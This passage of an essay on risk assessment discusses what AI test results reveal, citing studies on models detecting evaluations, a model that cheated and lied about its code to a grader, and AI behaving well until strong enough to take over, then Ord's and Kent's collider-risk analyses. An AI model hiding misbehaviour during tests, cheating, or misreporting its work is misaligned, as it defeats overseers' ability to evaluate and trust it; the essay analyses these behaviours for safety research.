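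Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that we can learn much about the dangerous cases from the record so far. Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considers most current models pretty well aligned, but he argues that developers have met only the easy versions of the problem. People could still understand what models were doing by reading their work. When models misbehaved, they usually wrote down their reasons openly, and researchers could provoke the misbehaviour with made-up scenarios.

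Hubinger worries most about training AI systems to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a company. Such training rewards a system for gaining resources and influence. It might also produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which would have a reason to fake good behaviour until its developers stopped changing it. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. Almost two years later he thought developers had barely encountered the problem, because they had done so little training of this kind. OpenAI's 2026 model for long tasks, which had failures that the company's existing tests didn't catch, is a step towards such training.

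Hubinger does think that some of the evidence was reassuring. He had estimated a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce a dangerous model by itself. He lowered that to 1–5% after much larger models came through the stage without trouble. This is a sound use of extrapolation, because training the larger models tested the worry directly.

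Other researchers have become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Whether so large a change is justified depends on how well the good behaviour of existing models predicts the behaviour of models with different training and better opportunities to cause harm.

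### Whether AI systems recognize tests

Extrapolation is harder if an AI system can detect when people are testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They showed each model 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to be solving a real problem. The model's score for a record rose with the number of its answers that pointed to a test.

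The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would give a random test a higher score than a random piece of real use about 89% of the time. The weakest models reached 0.76. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did better than the company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which probably do better still.

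These figures describe what a model can do when asked directly, and it may not consider the question unprompted. The records of real use came from public sources and may not be typical. The models also tended to judge Claude's work as more natural than other systems' work, so their judgments partly reflected writing style.

A model that recognizes a test might still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being in a test. But models may notice a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the internal activity of each of six models to distinguish test prompts from real ones.

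In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six AI models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six handled these decisions worse in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction.

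*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the more worrying pattern in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In an artificial situation that tempted it to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began by saying that the situation was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and these figures come from one situation, so peralice calls the results very tentative.

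The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The added sentence stated both that Fable 5.2 was being tested and what the test measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the test's purpose is what matters. If so, a safety test partly measures whether the model has inferred what the testers want to see.

Developers have found signs of this in their own audits. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, contained internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The OpenAI study suggests that we shouldn't assume either answer.

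If a dangerous system does hide when it recognizes a test, a clean record means much less. In the earlier example, a 10% suspicion fell to about 2.2% after a weaker system behaved well, because a dangerous one would have visibly misbehaved 80% of the time. Suppose a dangerous system would see through the testing nine times in ten, and behave well whenever it did. It would then misbehave only 8% of the time, and a clean record would lower the suspicion only to

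(0.1 × 0.92) / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.092 / 0.992 ≈ 9.3%

Testers can improve their odds by running many tests. If a system had an independent one-in-ten chance of being fooled by each of 20 tests, it would mistake at least one for real use 88% of the time. But tests from the same developer may share giveaways. A patient system could also behave well unless it was sure that an opportunity to misbehave was real.

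Another approach is to interfere with a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that this worked because they had trained the difference into the model themselves. With an ordinary model, researchers don't know in advance how it would behave outside a test.

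### A system that answers questions without acting

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wants researchers to study the danger with a system that could be extremely intelligent but would be weak in a different way, with no goals and no means of acting in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

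Researchers could then ask it whether a superintelligent agent can be made reliably safe and, if so, how. Supporters of the strong version think only building the system can settle a similar question. An ordinary AI agent would be a poor adviser because it might have its own goals and recommend a design that served them, such as one with a back door that people could not detect.

Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to keep the Scientist AI from developing goals. Its training would score it against a fixed set of data, so it could not improve its score by changing the world. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. People could ask it to predict what would happen if nobody acted on its answer, which would prevent it from making predictions that come true only because people believe them. It would also learn to distinguish whether a sentence is true from whether someone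 wrote it, so that it would not simply repeat what people tend to say.

A theory could still contain a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues expect this to be rare because the system would favour short theories. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial probability, so ten bits of hidden instructions would divide it by 1,024. This works only if an honest theory can explain the data as well as the one with the agenda, without being longer. Bengio and colleagues think it can, but say the threat needs more research.

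The proposal leaves people with a smaller version of the original problem, since they would have to establish that a very capable system had no goals before trusting its advice. The system would also be easy to misuse, because someone could turn it into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into it.

Even a perfectly honest Scientist AI might not settle the dispute. If the data fit both a theory on which superintelligent agents are safe and one on which they are deadly, it should report uncertainty. It could still help by suggesting experiments to distinguish the theories and estimating which were too dangerous to run. Estimating the danger is especially valuable because the most informative experiment might be the terminal test itself.

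### Raising a collider's energy in stages

CERN raised the LHC's collision energy in stages. Starting at low power is a good precaution when harm grows gradually, because a small accident can warn of a larger one. The feared collider disasters would give no such warning. If the lightest possible black hole had a mass of 10 TeV, a collider running at 8 TeV could not make one, and years of safe running would not show what would happen at 13 TeV. Vacuum decay could not happen on a small scale first. Running at lower energies helped mainly by letting physicists check the theories behind their safety arguments. For example, RHIC's results supported the model that predicted fewer strangelets at the LHC.

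AI is better suited than colliders to a gradual approach in this respect, because a system can cheat on a task or lie to a user without ending the world. But an AI system that wanted control might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, because it expected an earlier attempt to fail. Its misbehaviour could then jump from nothing to a takeover. Collider tests don't have this problem, because protons don't choose how to behave at 8 TeV based on what they could achieve at 13 TeV.

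People would get a warning only from systems that try too early or hide their intentions badly. Hubinger thought the misaligned models of 2025 fit this description, but expected later ones to hide better. Peralice's tests of Fable 5.2 already show a small sign of this. When the grading software flagged the model for cheating, the model's account of its work was convincing enough that peralice at first suspected a fault in the software. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had lied about what was in its code.

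## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Safety reviews can produce very small probabilities. According to Johnson, Mangano told an Oxford conference in July 2008 that if the LHC could make dangerous black holes, the chance that a white dwarf would have survived by luck was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody calculates reliably enough to justify such a figure. Someone who had checked one calculation every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10¹⁸, so even one mistake would mean an error rate far above 10⁻⁴⁰.

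Toby Ord had raised this problem in April on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. He pointed out that physicists relying on Newton's mechanics in the late nineteenth century would have seen no chance that an experiment could curve space and time, and would have been wrong despite being as confident as CERN's directors. Ord thought physicists had less excuse for confidence in 2008, because they already knew that relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together. Ord and colleagues then expressed the point as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*, published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010.

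### The formula

As before, X is the catastrophe and A is the safety argument being sound. The catastrophe can happen with the argument sound or with it unsound (written ¬A). These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. The chance of a wet and windy day, for instance, is the chance of rain multiplied by the chance of wind on a rainy day. Applying this rule to both terms gives

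P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). In the example that Ord and colleagues use, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and gives it a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that disaster would be unlikely even then, and puts that chance at one in 1,000 too. The risk is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

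or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. More precise physics would hardly help this reader. If the physicists improved their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve it.

The formula also covers reports that call a disaster impossible. That sets P(X|A) to zero and leaves the second term untouched.

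The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Ord and colleagues note that it might turn a 10% risk into 10.001%, which is too small a change to care about. An extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire also deserves little thought, unlike the same added chance of a billion deaths.

The idea has spread beyond colliders. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, distinguishes the probability a model gives from the confidence a reader should have after allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the same distinction for arguments about AI.

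### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split argument error into three kinds. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth starts from a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, choosing values for the asteroid's position and speed and deciding which planets to include. Finally, the astronomer calculates. The argument is sound only if the theory (T) and the model (M) are adequate and the calculation (C) is correct:

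P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

A theory can be adequate without being true. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, but it is accurate enough for most asteroids, though useless for electrons in an atom. P(C), the probability that the calculation is correct, is not conditional on the theory or model because Ord and colleagues assume that an arithmetical slip is equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. If each of the three factors is 99.9%, the argument has about a 0.3% chance of being unsound.

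Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's age of the Earth. Kelvin calculated that the planet would have taken 20 to 40 million years to cool to its present temperature. Physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, so he could not have included the heat it produces. The true age is about 4.5 billion years.

The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1 March 1954 shows how a model can fail. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear theory but had left out a reaction in which fast neutrons break up lithium-7 and release more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) cites the test as proof that a team of world-class scientists can make such a mistake. Most of the collider bounds have margins far larger than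 a factor of two to four, so an error of that size would not undermine them. But a missing reaction is more worrying than a wrong number, because a margin chosen without knowing about the reaction may be too small to cover it.

Some calculation errors are very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. Others stay hidden until someone runs a program on inputs outside its usual range. A search routine in the standard Java libraries had a bug that nobody found for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

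The three kinds overlap. Ord and colleagues say that leaving out radioactivity would count as a failed model today, and MIT Technology Review blames Castle Bravo on "flawed calculations". The split is more useful for finding mistakes than for computing P(A).

### How often scientists are wrong

To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues looked for existing counts of mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. But many bad papers in obscure journals go unnoticed because readers examine them less closely than papers in leading journals. Cokol and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for this, and estimated that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since a paper can have a serious flaw and never be retracted.

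They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were flawed. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues guessed that people who assess risks are better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so their error rate would be lower, but not by many orders of magnitude. They settled on a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation.

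These figures are a poor match for collider physics because retraction is partly a punishment for misconduct. Ord and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors, but other samples differ greatly. In *Characteristics of Retractions from Korean Medical Journals in the KoreaMed Database*, only 5 of 114 retracted papers contained a scientific error, while 66 were duplicate publications. *The continued citation of retracted publications in dentistry* attributes 80 of 136 retractions to ethical misconduct and 37 to distorted science.

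The raw retraction rate has also risen. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* found 6 retractions per 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2022, nearly ten times the rate that Ord and colleagues quote. More fraud and closer scrutiny seem likelier explanations than scientists becoming ten times worse at reasoning.

The 11% figure has a different weakness, since most of those flaws were rounding and transcription errors, which rarely overturn a conclusion. Ord and colleagues also concede that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer mistakes than those in the applied sciences.

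The astronomer Mike Brotherton (2009) pointed out that an average paper gets a few readers, whereas physicists had spent years checking the LHC argument and answering its critics. He thought nobody could say how likely an error was in such a case, "except to say it is smaller than usual".

Checking a safety argument reduces the chance that it is wrong. In the comments on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a 2008 blog post, one participant cited research in which a check typically finds about 80% of errors. If three independent checks each found 80% of errors, a 1% chance of error would fall to 0.01 × 0.2³, or 0.008%.

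But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. In 2007, one of the LHC's magnets broke apart during a test. Engineers had reviewed the design four times between 1998 and 2002, and the director of Fermilab, the laboratory that built it, said they were "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces". Johnson also tells this story, which concerns engineering rather than a safety argument but is closer to the case in question than drug charts are.

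The biomedical figures are therefore good evidence against treating a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰, or even 10⁻⁹, as the whole risk. But they can't show whether P(¬A) for the LHC was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

### The figures for RHIC and the LHC

P(¬A) can also be estimated by counting the steps in an argument. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 in the paper by Dar and colleagues, which bounded the risk from strangelets at RHIC at two in a billion per year. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

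1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

This is about 1.5 million times the bound. With their earlier figure of one in 1,000 per simple calculation, it would be about 3%.

The comparison makes the bound look worse than it is, because most errors would not make it useless. Some would have made the bound too cautious. Even if an error had made it ten times too low, the yearly risk would still be below two in 100 million. The 0.3% is the chance of any mistake, so the chance of one big enough to hide a serious danger must be smaller, though nobody has worked out by how much.

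For the LHC, Ord and colleagues turned the question round and asked what someone would have to believe to go ahead. The world had about 6.5 billion people, so the expected deaths are 6.5 × 10⁹ × P(X). They took a limit of 1,000 expected deaths purely as an illustration. P(X) must then be below 1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹), or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The first term of the formula cannot be negative, so the second has to fit under the same ceiling:

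P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

They assumed a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, which they considered generous. P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, must then be below 0.15%. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumed chance of a flaw.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Highest acceptable chance of disaster if it is |
|---|---|
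| 1 in 100 | 0.0015% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.015% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Any value |

Ord and colleagues thought it "overly bold" to put P(X|¬A), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is wrong, below 0.15% without a substantial argument. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety, but left open that further checks could lower the chance of a flaw.

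Yet the paper's example of a report that puts a risk at one in a billion uses 0.1% for P(X|¬A). With that value, the LHC's risk comes to 10⁻⁷, or 650 expected deaths, and the collider passes. The example uses 0.1% only to show how the formula works, so this is not a contradiction. But the collider would fail if the guess were 0.2%, and there is little evidence for either value.

Ord did estimate the total risk. A journalist who heard his talk at the Oxford conference wrote it up for Reason under the headline "A 1-in-1,000 Chance\* of Gotterdammerung". That figure was for the chance that the physics was flawed, but the headline presented it as the chance that the world would end. The asterisk marks a correction, in which Ord puts the risk of disaster at between one in 10,000 and one in a million. That is 6,500 to 650,000 expected deaths, which is over the illustrative limit even at the low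 end.

### Objections that Ord and colleagues answer

More doubt does not always mean more danger, and a flaw in the argument might mean that the risk is lower than reported. Rearranging the formula shows when this happens:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The true risk is higher than the reported risk if disaster is more likely when the safety argument is flawed than when it is sound. When the reported risk is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, allowing for that chance can lower the risk by at most 0.1% of its reported value, but it can raise it a thousandfold or more. Ord and colleagues accept that the same reasoning would lower the risk if the reported value were close to 100%.

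Independent arguments reduce the doubt about a safety case, as in the layered case for the LHC. They can't remove it completely, which is why some readers find the method hopeless, but what remains may be small enough to accept. Sandberg (2008), in *It is hard not to write satire*, tried this on a claim made in court that the liquid helium cooling the LHC might explode. He counted about seven independent reasons why it would not. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were wrong would be 10⁻²¹. At one in 100 each, it would be 10⁻¹⁴.

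He is surely right that the helium is safe, but the multiplication isn't valid if the seven reasons share a mistake, as the black hole arguments might.

A more mocking complaint is that under this method nobody could drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

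When the security expert Schneier (2009), in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, posted the paper's abstract, one reader supplied a mechanism. All matter might be happiest as a pencil, and a dropped pencil could start converting it. The reader allowed a one-in-10,000 chance that the arguments against "pencilets" were wrong and a one-in-ten chance that pencilets were real if so, and announced expected deaths in the millions. (The numbers actually give about 60,000, which is a small piece of evidence about calculation errors.)

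An invented mechanism does not refute the reply, because anyone can invent an opposite one. In *Better safe than sorry*, Aaronson demanded that the LHC start immediately and run until someone proved it safe to switch off, in case aliens visited and found that humanity had not yet produced a Higgs boson. Another of Schneier's readers made the point seriously, suggesting that physics learned at the LHC might one day be critical to human survival.

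Anyone who accepts that the risks cancel for pencils has to explain why they don't cancel for colliders. Sandberg answers that black holes at the LHC, unlike killer tomatoes, follow from physical theories that nobody has ruled out. Johnson relies on a similar distinction. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed had told the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule quantum-mechanical chance of the LHC making dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, since no critic was worried about the tiny quantum chance that attaches to everything. In the same way, a tobacco company could dismiss the risk of cancer by pointing out that a cigarette might turn into dynamite.

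This seems to me to be the right line to draw, but it is blurry.

Sandberg himself was uneasy about it. Billions of people believe in gods who might punish impiety, and he found it hard to argue that such gods were improbable enough, compared with extra dimensions, to leave out of a safety review. He wrote that when stakes are this high, barely possible risks are too numerous and vague for anyone to know which to ignore. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection for AI and argues that it is irrelevant in that case, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny.

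Mangano objected at the conference that he could apply Ord's figure of one in 1,000 "to everything". He could, but the stakes in nearly everything else are too low for the correction to matter.

Finally, the paper by Ord and colleagues might itself be wrong. They agree, and apply their own method to it. Say there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% still counts:

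0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

Even a reader who thinks they are probably wrong should therefore put the risk about 100 times higher than the report does.

### Where P(X|¬A) could come from

None of these replies supplies a value for P(X|¬A), and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Sandberg, in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), compares the problem to drawing from an urn of ten black and ten white balls. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half until a demon tampers with the urn. The demon may have removed some balls, or added red ones, or frogs, so the chance now depends on possibilities that nobody can list.

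If the flaw is an arithmetical slip that has nothing to do with whether the collider is dangerous, a reader who discovers it should return to what they believed before hearing the argument. But the reader would struggle to estimate the probability that a new collider destroys the world without any case for its safety. A flaw in the theory is even harder to deal with, because the same gap in physics that spoils the argument could also make the collider dangerous.

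Another way to estimate this chance is to list the rival theories. *Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) discusses improbable theories that predict catastrophe with high probability, and Plaga's account of black holes is roughly such a theory. If a theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of being true and gives a 10% chance of disaster, it adds one in 100,000 to the risk. But the list can include only theories that somebody has thought of.

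The record of past predictions doesn't help much either. Commenters on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* proposed counting how often small groups of scientists had predicted a disaster and been right. Another commenter replied that for predictions of the Earth's destruction, the success rate is obviously zero. But this is another observation selection effect, because anyone alive to count would find a rate of zero however dangerous the past had been. People also can't give every minority theory a one-in-1,000 chance, because the probabilities of more than 1,000 mutually exclusive theories would then add up to more than 100%.

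The remaining option is to ask experts. A commenter on Brotherton's blog cited a 2004 survey of physicists on the chance that black holes do not evaporate. The 15 answers ranged from zero to 50%, with a median of 2%. The physicists were estimating only the chance that one safety argument fails, not the chance of disaster if it does. People who agree on a method may still disagree on the number. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that influenza research causes a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

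*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends using rough numbers because people who have to decide have nothing better. That is fair, but multiplying one rough guess by another does not make it more reliable. Ord had made a similar point in reply to a comment on his first post, where he wrote that he wanted CERN to be honest about how little its numbers could show, rather than to give a precise probability.

### Flawed arguments with true conclusions

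A bad argument can still reach the right answer. One of Schneier's readers imagined publishing a paper to show that a pink unicorn would not impale him. Even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of being impaled is not one in 10,000. The formula accounts for this through P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is wrong, which can be set as low as there is reason to set it. Reason's headline mistakenly left that term out.

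Johnson comes close to leaving out the chance of disaster if the safety assessment is wrong. He uses the error rates for retractions and statistical results to suggest that the ceiling on the LHC's risk must reflect something like a one-in-ten or one-in-100 chance that the assessment is wrong. He adds that a wrong assessment would not make the LHC dangerous. The ceiling is valid, since the risk cannot exceed the chance of disaster if the assessment is right plus the chance that it is wrong, but it is so high that we learn almost nothing from it about the LHC in particular. Johnson (2021), in *Uncertain Risks*, makes the more promising suggestion that judges assess the reliability of a safety case qualitatively.

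The RHIC case shows that a safety argument can be flawed without the machine being dangerous. Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety argument before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it for observation selection effects. This is good evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an important argument, but the corrected bound on the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw gave people little reason to fear RHIC. The 1999 assurance about black holes was also flawed, and the longer analysis that replaced it still found no danger.

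Sandberg's *Don't Worry* discusses an older example, a magazine article published two years before the Manhattan Project. The article reassured readers that uranium experiments would not blow them up, because a French team had seen its chain reaction die out. It reported that most scientists thought such reactions would very likely die out in general. Physicists in Chicago proved this wrong in 1942 by achieving a self-sustaining chain reaction, though their experiment did not blow anyone up.

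These cases suggest that P(X|¬A) is well below one. They can't show that it is below 0.15%, partly because there are so few of them and partly because only survivors could compile the list. The record of smaller disasters is less biased by survival, and it includes Castle Bravo, where a flawed prediction led to a death. Ord and colleagues recommend using such records, where they exist, to check whether a method that predicts rare catastrophes also predicts the right number of common accidents.

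They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and looking for different theories that lead to the same answer. They think such measures could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. If checking reduced the LHC's P(¬A) from one in 10,000 to one in ten million, there would be only 650 expected deaths even if a flaw made disaster certain, so the risk would stay within the limit of 1,000 whatever the value of P(X|¬A). A reduction that large would require checkers who didn't share the assumptions of the people they were checking.

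## How small the risk would have to be

Even if everyone trusted a risk figure, somebody would still have to decide whether it was low enough. Kent found that hardly anyone in the debate over RHIC had tried to decide this. Dar and colleagues called their bound "safe and stringent" without naming a limit it had to meet. In its revised report, the Brookhaven committee declined to decide what risk would be acceptable. Kent wanted people to agree on a limit before anyone assessed an experiment, because reassurance without one can look like public relations for a decision already made.

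### From bounds to expected deaths

Kent multiplied the bounds from the Moon and from supernovae by the world's population, then about six billion. The table shows the results for ten years of running RHIC.

| Source of the bound | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
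| Supernovae, destruction over a billion years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| The Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

In the journal version of his paper, Kent gave the last bound as twice its correct value because he had copied it wrongly. He corrected the error in 2015.

Kent notes that a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is similar to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, which few people worry about. He used two standard assumptions from risk analysis to show that a risk of this size is not negligible when everyone would die together. The first is that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one. The second is that society dislikes gambling with lives, so a gamble is at least as bad as suffering its average result for certain. Together, they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain.

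Kent then considered how many certain deaths people would have accepted for the sake of RHIC. He guessed that most would say fewer than about ten, and thought it clear that no government would have approved 120.

Álvaro De Rújula, who worked on the supernova bound and led CERN's panel, told New Scientist that multiplying the bound by the world's population was "absurd". His objection is fair if someone reads the result as a forecast. But Dar and colleagues had offered their bound as sufficient reassurance by itself, so Kent's rule of assuming the worst applies to it. A better defence would have been that the theoretical arguments implied a true risk far below the bound. The Brookhaven committee took this position in its revised report, and Kent did not dispute it.

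### Limits from radiation policy

For a stricter standard, Kent turned to the rules for burying solid nuclear waste in Britain. The National Radiological Protection Board required the operator of a disposal site to keep the risk of serious harm below 10⁻⁵ per year, and to go on reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. These figures applied to the people most exposed, usually between a few and a few hundred. Kent took a typical accident to kill about five people, so at a risk of 10⁻⁶ the expected deaths are 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year. The risk of killing six billion people that gives the same number is

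5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶

or roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent concluded that an acceptable risk should be well below this. The main supernova bound, spread over ten years, is two million times higher. Even the bound of 10⁻¹² per year that Tegmark and Bostrom later calculated is a thousand times too high.

The step from nuclear waste to colliders is open to question. The British rules limit the risk to each exposed person, and someone could apply that same limit to a collider. A risk of 10⁻⁶ per year would then pass, although it means 6,000 expected deaths a year. Kent's much lower limit depends on counting total deaths instead. Counting total deaths seems the better way to judge a danger to everyone, but the radiation board had not adopted it as a rule for such dangers.

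Kent's limit falls further if future generations count. He supposed that humanity might last for the billion years that the Earth has left, with a population of about 10¹⁰ and lifespans of about 100 years. The number of future lives at stake is then

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷

This is about ten million times the present population, which lowers the limit from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²² per year. The radiation board gave him some support here, because it said in its guidelines that people living at any time in the future should have at least as much protection as people alive now.

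Kent called this calculation crude, and its result depends heavily on how long humanity would otherwise survive. If people could expect only another 10,000 years, the future lives at stake would be about 100 times the present population, and the limit would be 10⁻¹⁷. Kent also acknowledged that it is unclear who loses when people who might have lived are never born. He suggested asking instead whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Anyone who thinks so must put a high value on future lives, since the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases.

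### Benefits, progress and asteroids

Kent partly accepted the objection that he counts the possible harm from a risk and ignores what people gain by taking it. His argument about 120 certain deaths already takes the benefits into account, because people who would refuse to accept those deaths know that they would be giving up the physics. The limit of 10⁻¹⁵ leaves the benefits out, and he conceded that it might be too strict.

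It probably is. If RHIC's results had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of leading to a discovery that saves a million lives, the expected benefit would be 0.001 lives saved per year, about 170 times the expected deaths at Kent's limit. Kent answered that research might also lead to unforeseen harm, though people who think science has done more good than harm overall can still expect a net benefit. His better reply is that benefits can make a risk worth taking but can't make it negligible, and RHIC's defenders had not told the public that the risk was worth taking.

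Kent's test of certain deaths also gives a different answer when a project saves lives. A government would probably approve a vaccine that saved a million people even if it was sure to kill 120. The limit of about ten deaths is therefore a judgement about what a physics experiment is worth, and it doesn't automatically apply to a technology with much larger benefits.

Others objected that such strict limits would halt progress. Kent thought this defeatist, because more theoretical work on RHIC, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal. He accepted that some interesting experiments would have to wait or never happen, and said people should reconsider the policy if it proved impossible to apply.

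The chance that a safety argument is flawed makes this objection stronger than it was when Kent answered it. Suppose the argument for an experiment has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. To keep the total risk below 10⁻¹⁵, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below 10⁻¹¹, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify a figure that low. Further research in physics may lower the bound on the risk, but physicists can't easily become that sure of their own reasoning.

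Some policymakers at CERN and Brookhaven preferred a looser standard, the "asteroid test". Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid impact, or much smaller in the stricter version. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for a chance that humanity would survive, the yearly risk of extinction from such an impact is between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. A risk of 10⁻⁹ per year would have meant six expected deaths a year.

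Kent did not accept that an existing danger could justify adding another. Nearly everyone alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend those deaths by pointing out how many people die naturally. Asteroids are also a poor example of an unavoidable risk, because people can look for them and may be able to deflect them. Comparing risks helps in deciding which to work on first. But a hundred experiments, each only just less risky than the asteroids, would together be about a hundred times as dangerous.

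### When the estimates are percentages

Few people who worry about AI need an argument about risks as small as 10⁻¹⁵. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance of something like human extinction, and 10% on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey.

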